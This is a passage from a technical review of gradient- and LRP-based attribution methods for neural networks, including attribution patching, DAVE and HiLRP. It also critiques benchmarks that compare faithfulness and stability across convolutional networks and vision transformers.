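On the transformers, the sign of Input×Gradient's top score was wrong half the time, slightly more often than for random scores. IG did only a little better. On the older models, both methods usually got the sign right, and IG scored best on three of the four other faithfulness measures that Liu and colleagues computed.

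Raw attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a token that counts against the prediction. Multiplying them by their gradients adds a sign, but the gradient's size also matters. On Yelp reviews, the violation rate was 31 per cent for raw attention, 16 per cent with only the gradient's sign, 15 per cent with only its size, and 2 per cent with both.

Liu and colleagues suspect that depth causes the difference between the two groups of models. When they added nonlinear layers to the older models, violations rose for almost every method. That fits the small examples above, where Input×Gradient has the correct sign for every single removal in both the product and the normalisation, so neither operation alone reduces its signs to chance. The signs probably become unreliable because the slope at the input of a deep network differs too much from the average slope along the path to removal.

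The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the transformers were tested only on questions about images, while the older models were also tested on text. The test also evaluates only one token per input and omits the plain gradient and the repaired forms of LRP.

### Attribution patching inside the network

Researchers who study the internals of language models often want to score components, such as attention heads, rather than input tokens. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as two sentences that differ in one name. They then replace one component's activation a from the first run with its activation a* from the second and measure how the output changes. Each component needs its own pass through the model.

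Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient computation:

estimated change = Σ (a* − a) · ∂f/∂a

The sum is over the numbers in the component's activation. Apart from the sign, this is Input×Gradient with the activation in place of the input and the second prompt as the baseline. It assumes the gradient stays constant between a and a*. Averaging the gradient over points between the two gives an IG version, and replacing the gradient with LRP's modified one gives an LRP version.

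For a product p × v, the gradient estimate is exact when only one factor is patched. With p = 0.5 and v = 4, changing v to 1 lowers the output by 1.5, which matches the estimate of (1 − 4) × 0.5 = −1.5. If p also changes to 0.1, the output falls by 1.9, but the estimates for v and p are −1.5 and −1.6, which sum to −3.1. The IG version gives −0.9 for v and −1.0 for p, which sum to the true change.

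Saturated attention causes a larger error. Suppose a token's matching score is 6 higher than the only other token's, giving it a weight of 0.998, and the patch lowers this difference to −2. The weight then drops to 0.12. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.02 instead of 0.88. AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the same small slope, so it doesn't correct the error, and LRP with constant attention weights predicts no change at all. Averaging the slope over enough points between the original and patched values gives the right answer.

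With normalisation, LRP can be the more accurate method instead. In the example at (3, 4), patching x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.6. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.38, while the version with a constant norm predicts 0.6. Patching x₂ to zero raises the output by 0.4, and here the gradient is closer: it predicts a rise of 0.38, while the constant-norm version predicts no change. Which correction helps more therefore depends on whether the patched component feeds the scores, the values or the norm.

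Achtibat and colleagues directly changed the activity of neurons that AttnLRP had picked out. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP gave high relevance to a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, which AttnLRP had linked to sweets, the model placed ice bears in "the candy store". Amplifying a neuron associated with dryness changed the answer to "desert". The neurons can influence the output, but forcing a neuron far above its normal activity doesn't measure how much it contributed to the original answer. Achtibat and colleagues didn't compare these results with those for neurons chosen by Input×Gradient or IG.

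### DAVE and the gradient of vision transformers

In vision transformers, the gradient has a visible fault: maps at the level of pixels often show a grid that follows the edges of the patches. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, trace part of the problem to the same input-dependent factors. They write each layer as an operator that depends on the input and then acts on it, F(X) = L(X)X + B. For an attention layer, L(X) contains the attention weights. The product rule splits the derivative into two parts:

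derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L)·X

The first part is called the effective transformation and the second the operator variation. The operator variation can be much larger than the effective transformation even when the operator barely changes. For example, let L(x) = 1 + 0.01·sin(1000x). Near x = 1, L stays between 0.99 and 1.01, but the operator variation oscillates between about −10 and 10.

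DAVE computes an attribution in three stages:

1. It drops the operator variation in every layer, by detaching attention weights, norms and the gates in the activation functions.
2. It averages the effective transformation over 50 altered copies of the image, with random flips, rotations of up to 20 degrees, small shifts and added noise. Each result is turned back to the original position before averaging.
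3. It multiplies the average by the input.

The first stage closely resembles the repair proposed by Ali and colleagues. Detaching the gate in an activation function g also replaces the slope of g with g(z)/z, which is LRP's multiplier. The second stage suppresses the grid, because the patch edges stay in place while the object moves.

Wróbel and colleagues evaluated four vision transformers on GridPG, the test with four photographs in a grid. The table gives the scores as percentages, and attribution spread evenly across the grid would score 25. DeiT and DeiT-III use improved training recipes, and DINO was trained without labels before a final classification layer was added.

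| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B/16 | DeiT-III-B/16 | DINO ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Input×Gradient | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

Multiplying by the input made almost no difference here. Input×Gradient and SmoothGrad differed by less than 2 points on every model, and IG beat both by 0.2 to 7 points. Changing how the gradient passes through attention and normalisation mattered far more, except on DINO, where AttnLRP barely beat IG. Wróbel and colleagues mostly used default settings for the competing methods, but AttnLRP's γ needs tuning for each vision transformer, so AttnLRP may have scored higher with tuning.

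DAVE scored between 78.6 and 83.4 per cent on energy, the share of positive attribution inside the box around the object, while Input×Gradient scored between 55.3 and 70.0. An older LRP-based method for transformers scored higher than DAVE on ViT-B/16, with 80.8 per cent against 78.6. DAVE also did well on B-cos transformers, whose layers are designed so that their combined weights explain the prediction. Its GridPG score on one of them was 84.0 per cent, compared with 79.7 for the model's built-in explanation and 55.7 for Input×Gradient.

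These are mainly tests of location. Rao and colleagues pointed out that on GridPG, attribution outside the target photograph may be correct. The evidence on faithfulness is a deletion test that sets pixels to zero, starting with those with the lowest attributions. DAVE's probability curves were among the flattest in that test.

Wróbel and colleagues also claim that DAVE is more stable, but they support this with example images and the flat deletion curves, not with a measure such as Max-Sensitivity. Averaging over rotated and shifted copies makes the maps follow small movements of the image. They give no scores for the first stage alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from dropping the operator variation and how much from the averaging. Comparing DAVE with SmoothGrad doesn't separate the two effects, because SmoothGrad averages over noise but not over rotations or shifts.

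Dropping the operator variation also changes what the attribution is faithful to. In the sine example, the function responds to a tiny step at a rate of up to about 10, and the full gradient gives this rate correctly. DAVE's first stage gives a rate of about 1, which is wrong for the tiny step but close to the overall change in output between x = 0 and x = 1.

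## Benchmarks across convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the experiments so far used one kind of network, so they can't show whether a ranking of attribution methods on a convolutional network also holds on a transformer. Newer benchmarks run the same methods and measures on both. Their results for the plain gradient and IG often conflict, and some rescale the attribution maps before scoring, which affects the result.

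### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 attribution methods on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlines drawn around the objects. Their eight classifiers combine information from different parts of the image in different ways:

- ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring positions.
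- ViT-B/16 is the standard vision transformer, in which every patch can attend to every other.
- Swin-B restricts attention to small windows and shifts the windows between layers.
- PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of keys and values before computing attention.
- MaxViT-S alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid over the whole image.
- MobileViT-v2 mixes convolution with attention.
- EfficientViT-B1 and B2 use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a cheaper product.

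The table gives two of their measures. They estimated Max-Sensitivity, where lower is better, from three slightly altered copies of each image. For Faithfulness Estimate, where higher is better, they hid 448 features at a time and measured how well the attributions of the hidden features agreed with the change in output. Each cell lists the scores for the plain gradient, Input×Gradient and IG, in that order.

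| Network | Max-Sensitivity | Faithfulness Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.770 / 0.905 / 0.887 | 0.138 / −0.001 / 0.035 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.692 / 3.291 / 1.110 | −0.050 / −0.083 / 0.016 |
| Swin-B | 1.240 / 1.390 / 1.114 | 0.159 / 0.053 / 0.079 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.892 / 1.035 / 1.085 | 0.228 / 0.138 / 0.213 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.123 / 1.324 / 1.211 | 0.307 / 0.086 / −0.056 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.804 / 0.917 / 0.858 | 0.044 / 0.043 / 0.011 |
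| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.787 / 0.955 / 0.913 | 0.114 / 0.002 / 0.076 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.930 / 1.061 / 1.745 | 0.156 / 0.073 / 0.028 |

Input×Gradient was less stable than the plain gradient on all eight networks, by 12 to 22 per cent. It also had a lower Faithfulness Estimate on all eight, although the gap on MobileViT-v2 was only 0.001. IG was more stable than the gradient only on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, and more faithful only on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad was more stable than all three methods on every network.

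Nishankar and colleagues' tests show no significant difference between any two of these three methods. They ranked the 11 methods that run on every network and used a Friedman test to check whether the ranks differ more than chance would explain. The ranks do differ for Max-Sensitivity, but a follow-up test counts two methods as different only if their average ranks are at least 5.34 places apart. That threshold is nearly half the scale because there are only eight networks. For Faithfulness Estimate, the Friedman test just misses significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

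Comparing two methods directly is a less strict test. The gradient beat Input×Gradient on all eight networks. If the two were equally likely to win on each network, one of them would win on all eight with a probability of 0.8 per cent. The gradient's lead is probably not chance, though the networks share training data and many other pairs could be compared. The gradient was also more stable than IG on six of the eight networks, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 29 per cent of the time.

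The gradient was much less stable on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, with a Max-Sensitivity 3.5 times as high, while IG's was only 1.25 times as high. IG averages gradients along a path, which would explain its smaller increase if the gradient at the input changes quickly in ViT-B/16. But a few images may dominate these figures. In a rerun on 100 images with ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had a mean of 18.1 but a median of 2.0. There are no medians for the gradient.

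Multiplying the gradient by the input changed the share of attribution inside the object's outline by at most 0.03 on every network. Both the plain gradient and Input×Gradient scored between 0.28 and 0.46, and a random map would score 0.18. Integrated Gradients takes longer to compute, at about 480 milliseconds per image, compared with 22 for Input×Gradient and 32 for the plain gradient.

Rankings of all the methods carried over only weakly between networks. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.48), and it fell to 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The methods were ranked on localisation using the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies in a box around the object. The correlations therefore don't measure how well rankings of faithfulness or stability carry over.

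### What absolute values remove

Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every attribution and rescale each map from 0 to 1 before computing any measure. This puts methods with different units on one scale, and Grad-CAM never gives negative values anyway. But completeness depends on signs, because negative contributions have to cancel part of the positive ones.

The linear model f = 3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄, evaluated at the input (1, −1, 1, −1), shows the effect on a removal test. Negative inputs are normal for these classifiers because standard preprocessing subtracts the average colour, which makes darker pixels negative. The last column gives the correlation between each attribution and the fall in score when each feature is set to zero in turn.

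| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fall in score* | *3* | *−3* | *1* | *−1* | |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Absolute gradient | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute Input×Gradient | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example, Input×Gradient predicts every change exactly, but taking absolute values removes its advantage over the gradient. The low Faithfulness Estimates therefore apply to heatmaps of absolute values and don't show that signed Input×Gradient or IG scores are unfaithful. The example can't explain why the gradient did better than Input×Gradient on real networks, because here the two absolute maps are identical.

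Taking absolute values can also hide instability. In the earlier ridge example, f = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, a tiny step flipped both signs of the IG attribution. The attributions before and after the step are 2.81 apart, but their absolute values are only 0.014 apart, so IG would score as almost perfectly stable on the benchmark in this example.

Diffuse maps may have an advantage on Max-Sensitivity as well. On ViT-B/16, the three most stable methods were attention rollout (which multiplies attention weights across layers), RISE and SmoothGrad. They also produced the least concentrated maps. Nishankar and colleagues note that attention rollout is stable but its maps are nearly flat and locate the object poorly.

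The scale of the stability scores isn't clear either. Two maps of 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1 can be at most 224 apart, yet Grad-CAM++ reached 523 on one image in the rerun. Either the rerun used unscaled maps or the measure includes a further division. The scores therefore can't safely be compared with Max-Sensitivity values in other papers, although methods can still be compared within the benchmark.

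### Faithfulness correlation near zero

Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation, which Ancona and colleagues had used successfully on smaller networks. Here the average score was between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method on every network, and the Friedman test showed no consistent ranking (p = 0.57).

Nishankar and colleagues point out that all the averages are smaller than the standard deviation across single images, which is about 0.23. With that much variation, a single image's score is unreliable, but an average over 1,000 images is much more precise. Its standard error would be about 0.007, while the reported averages are typically about 0.03 away from zero. Some differences on individual networks may therefore be real, but they don't favour the same methods from one network to the next.

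Two choices in the set-up probably push the scores towards zero. Each test changed only 224 randomly chosen features, less than half a per cent of the image, which may hardly affect a modern classifier. Taking absolute values also hides whether a change raises or lowers the model's score. In the linear example, the correlation for the absolute maps stays at zero no matter how many features are removed at a time. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the configuration they tested, which used 20 random subsets per image instead of the usual 100.

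### Natural and medical images

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP's image encoder in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, including images of blood cells, retinas and abdominal organs. They scored only images that the network classified correctly. Input×Gradient isn't among the 11 methods, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of multiplying the gradient by the input.

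On ImageNet, IG did better than the plain gradient on every measure with every network. Each cell gives the gradient, then IG.

| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 / 0.320 | 0.086 / 0.055 | 0.087 / 0.083 | 0.477 / 0.350 |
| ViT-Base | 0.257 / 0.404 | 0.163 / 0.143 | 0.096 / 0.093 | 0.336 / 0.256 |
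| CLIP | 0.173 / 0.298 | 0.093 / 0.068 | 0.139 / 0.131 | 0.351 / 0.339 |

The results differed on the medical images. The next table shows on how many of the ten datasets each method did better with ResNet-50. It includes the Performance Information Curve (PIC), which measures how much of the original confidence returns as a blurred image is restored, starting with the regions with the highest attributions.

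| Measure | Gradient better | IG better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Deletion | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Infidelity | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| PIC | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 9 | 1 | 0 |

IG still led on insertion and deletion, but the gradient was more stable on nine of the ten datasets. Some of these gaps were tiny, such as 0.434 against 0.440 on one set of organ scans, while others were large, such as 0.276 against 0.462 on breast ultrasound. Both PIC ties came from datasets on which the network gave nearly all images the same label, so PIC was 0.500 for every method.

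Kowsar and colleagues average the ranks from six measures into one overall ranking. On ResNet-50 the gradient comes second and IG eighth, even though IG won most of the insertion and deletion comparisons. AIC should record whether the restored image gets the correct label, and PIC should record confidence, but their columns in the detailed results are identical for every method. The overall rank therefore counts one measure twice, and that measure favours the gradient on the medical images.

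Kowsar and colleagues also used different vision transformers for the two kinds of image, with a standard ViT-Base for ImageNet and MedViT-Base weights for the medical datasets. The patch size of the ViT-Base is given as 32 pixels in the text but 16 in the supplement. Because the models differ, a change in ranking between photographs and medical images may come from the network as well as the images. With MedViT-Base, the gradient was slightly more stable than IG on tissue slides (0.070 against 0.076) and kidney cells (0.060 against 0.073).

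### Why rescaling spoils Infidelity

Kowsar and colleagues rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect insertion or deletion, which use only the order of the features. Infidelity, however, needs the original values and signs.

The input change was Gaussian noise. The proofs about Infidelity show that this version of the metric tests for rates of change, so it already suits gradients better than contributions. Rescaling then prevents even a correct gradient from getting a perfect score.

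The table gives Infidelity, as a multiple of the noise variance, for the linear model f = 2x₁ − 2x₃, which ignores x₂. For the last column, each map is first multiplied by the constant that minimizes its Infidelity, as Yeh and colleagues did.

| Map | Scores | Infidelity | After the best multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, rescaled to 0–1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 5.25 | 4.8 |
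| Absolute gradient, rescaled to 0–1 | (1, 0, 1) | 10 | 8 |
| Always zero | (0, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 |

Rescaling gives the irrelevant feature a score of 0.5 and the strongest negative feature a score of 0. If one takes absolute values first, the exact gradient does no better than a map of zeros, even after multiplying it by the best constant. A rescaled map can therefore score poorly on Infidelity even when the attribution is correct.

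This may explain why Infidelity hardly differed between methods. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all 11 methods scored between 0.075 and 0.090. When maps carry little usable information about the direction of change, the score mostly reflects how much the noise changes the output, which is the same for every method. Kowsar and colleagues instead conclude that attribution methods differ mainly in stability.

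Comparing guided backpropagation with the plain gradient gives a rough idea of the random error in Infidelity scores. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, and standard vision transformers use GELU instead. On ViT-Base the two methods therefore produce the same maps and have identical insertion, deletion and PIC scores, yet their Infidelity scores are 0.096 and 0.098. IG's lead over the gradient on that network is only 0.003. On CLIP, guided backpropagation and the gradient differ by 0.004, and IG leads by 0.008.

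Some stability scores also look unreliable. Occlusion has a Max-Sensitivity of exactly 0 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to its deterministic sliding window. But the plain gradient is also deterministic and scored 0.477, because a deterministic method can still give a different map when the input changes. SmoothGrad was less stable than the plain gradient on ImageNet with all three networks (0.773 against 0.477 on ResNet-50), which contradicts both the proofs about smoothing and the results of Nishankar and colleagues. If each SmoothGrad map used a fresh random sample of noise, that could explain the result, since even two maps of the same image would differ. But IG combined with SmoothGrad used fewer noisy samples and was among the most stable methods.

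### LRP rules on ViT-B/16

LRP also did better than the plain gradient in a comparison independent of these two benchmarks. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass as a two-player game that starts at the output and moves back through the network. At each unit, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A pixel's attribution is the weighted share of routes that reach it on one player's turn, minus the weighted share that reach it on the other's.

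One version of the game reproduces the gradient exactly. Another reproduces the αβ rule of LRP, which distributes relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. With α = 2 and β = 1, a unit with a relevance of 1 gives 2 to its positive inputs and −1 to its negative ones. If its inputs contribute 3 and −2, the αβ rule gives them 2 and −1, while the epsilon rule gives them 3 and −2. The αβ rule therefore limits how large opposing contributions can become.

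The table gives results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-S. Pixel flipping and Selectivity are removal tests that start with the highest attributions. Lower scores are better on these tests and on both stability measures. Localisation is the share of attribution on the object, and higher is better.

| Method | Pixel flipping, first 20% | Selectivity | Max-Sensitivity | Average-Sensitivity | Localisation |
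|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 8.08 | 6.03 | 1.29 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 5.03 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 6.64 | 4.45 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| AttnLRP | 6.43 | 4.58 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 6.97 | 4.85 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Game tuned for localisation | 7.48 | 5.11 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

LRP with the gamma rule was more faithful and more stable than the plain gradient, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap on any of these measures. It also beat SmoothGrad on all of them. The removal tests used 565 images and the stability tests 200.

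The settings for each method came from a search for the best localisation on 50 other images. The gamma rule used γ = 2, while the plain gradient has no settings to tune. The search didn't directly optimise LRP for faithfulness or stability. But the result applies to one strong setting of the gamma rule, and LRP did poorly with a very small γ in Rao and colleagues' tests.

The table contains neither Input×Gradient nor IG, so it doesn't show how much the input factor contributes. LRP also scored best in the pixel-flipping test on two convolutional networks, with the epsilon rule on VGG-16 and the gamma rule on ResNet-50. The VGG-16 result bears more directly on the input factor, because the epsilon rule equals Input×Gradient on a ReLU network when ε is negligible, though a larger ε damps weak signals and could account for part of the lead. The most stable method on VGG-16 was a modified gradient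 that gives less weight to units with noisy inputs.

αβ-LRP, the most stable rule in the table, was also the least sensitive to changes in the model. After the weights of ViT-B/16 were fully randomised, αβ-LRP's maps had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of all the methods. Some of its stability may therefore come from structure in the image or the architecture rather than from what the network has learned. *Playing the Network Backward* proposes comparing the routes as well as the maps, and finds that the distribution of routes changes sharply under randomisation even where the maps stay similar. This shows that the calculation depends on the weights, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the map.

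### Relevance totals in newer transformers

LRP needs a rule for every operation in a network, and AttnLRP has none for steps such as merging neighbouring patches. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for four types of operation: linear maps, products of two quantities that depend on the input, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements of values. It holds attention weights and norms constant, as Ali and colleagues did, and uses the gamma rule for linear maps. A new architecture built from these four types of operation needs no new derivation.

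They first applied AttnLRP to five newer transformers without adding the missing rules. The table shows the total relevance at the input as a multiple of the logit, where 1 would mean exact conservation, with Pointing Game scores in brackets.

| Network | AttnLRP without the missing rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 (0.98) | 0.77 (0.96) |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 (0.80) | 0.38 (0.98) |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 (0.84) | 0.13 (0.96) |
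| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 (0.93) | 0.35 (0.97) |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 (0.89) | 0.16 (0.96) |

On four of the five networks, the relevance scores from the incomplete version of AttnLRP summed to zero, but the method still located the object in most images. A normalisation layer can make positive and negative relevance cancel without changing which pixel scores highest. Localisation tests therefore can't detect this failure, and a benchmark that discards signs would be unlikely to detect it.

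HiLRP's totals are better but still far from exact. Conservation holds to within rounding error for the tokens inside the network, but the gamma rule in the first layers changes the total, so only 13 to 77 per cent of the logit reaches the pixels. A user therefore can't read the pixel scores as shares of the whole prediction.

The paper also compares attributions with Shapley values for image segments, estimated by adding the segments in 64 random orders. The table gives the average rank correlation over 50 images, with a margin of error of about 0.06.

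| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |

Shapley values are contributions, so this test should favour IG over the gradient. IG was clearly ahead only on PVT-v2, and SmoothGrad matched or beat it on the other two networks. HiLRP agreed best with the Shapley values on all three networks.

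To test stability on Swin-T, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues shifted images by whole attention windows and compared the attribution maps after allowing for the shift. HiLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 0.90, against 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The test covers only this change to the image, not small noise or deliberate attacks.

HiLRP's wider comparison covers ten architectures. The paper reports each method's Pointing Game scores and concludes, like the other benchmark, that faithfulness correlation doesn't separate the methods. Eight of the networks also appear in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, which has the same first author and identical Pointing Game scores for the gradient, Input×Gradient and IG on those networks, so the shared scores count as one set of results. It is unclear how many images these scores are based on, because one paper reports 1,000 and the other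 100. The two additional networks are ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, and DeiT-B, a vision transformer. On ConvNeXt-B, the gradient scored 0.73, Input×Gradient 0.77 and IG 0.76. On DeiT-B, they scored 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58, all slightly worse than the roughly 0.6 expected from a randomly chosen pixel.

### Where the benchmarks overlap

The three benchmarks with stability scores share several comparisons on photographs. Each table cell gives the plain gradient's Max-Sensitivity, then the other method's. The scales differ between benchmarks, so values can only be compared within a cell.

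| Network and other method | Nishankar and colleagues | Kowsar and colleagues | *Playing the Network Backward* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, IG | 0.77 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.35 | – |
| ViT-Base, IG | 2.69 / 1.11 | 0.34 / 0.26 | – |
| ViT-Base, SmoothGrad | 2.69 / 0.70 | 0.34 / 0.90 | 1.29 / 0.60 |
| ViT-Base, AttnLRP | 2.69 / 0.93 | – | 1.29 / 0.46 |

On the standard vision transformer, IG was more stable than the gradient in both benchmarks that include it, and so was AttnLRP in both that include it. On ResNet-50, the two results for IG conflict. The benchmarks used different trained weights and processed the maps differently, and either difference could explain the conflict.

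The results also conflict on faithfulness for ResNet-50. The gradient had a higher Faithfulness Estimate than IG (0.138 against 0.035), but IG did better on insertion and deletion. Insertion and deletion are more informative about IG's original scores because they depend only on the ranking, which rescaling to 0–1 preserves. IG's better result there is also expected, since IG estimates each feature's contribution, which should predict the effect of replacing features better than the rate of change that the gradient measures. The Faithfulness Estimate result is for absolute values, which lack the signs that IG needs to predict the direction of a change.

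The ViT-B/16 results also show that LRP's stability comes mainly from its propagation rules, not from multiplying by the input. Input×Gradient and AttnLRP both multiply by the input, but in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, Max-Sensitivity (lower is more stable) was 3.29 for Input×Gradient and 0.93 for AttnLRP, compared with 2.69 for the plain gradient. Unlike Input×Gradient, which uses the ordinary gradient, AttnLRP changes how relevance passes through attention and normalisation.
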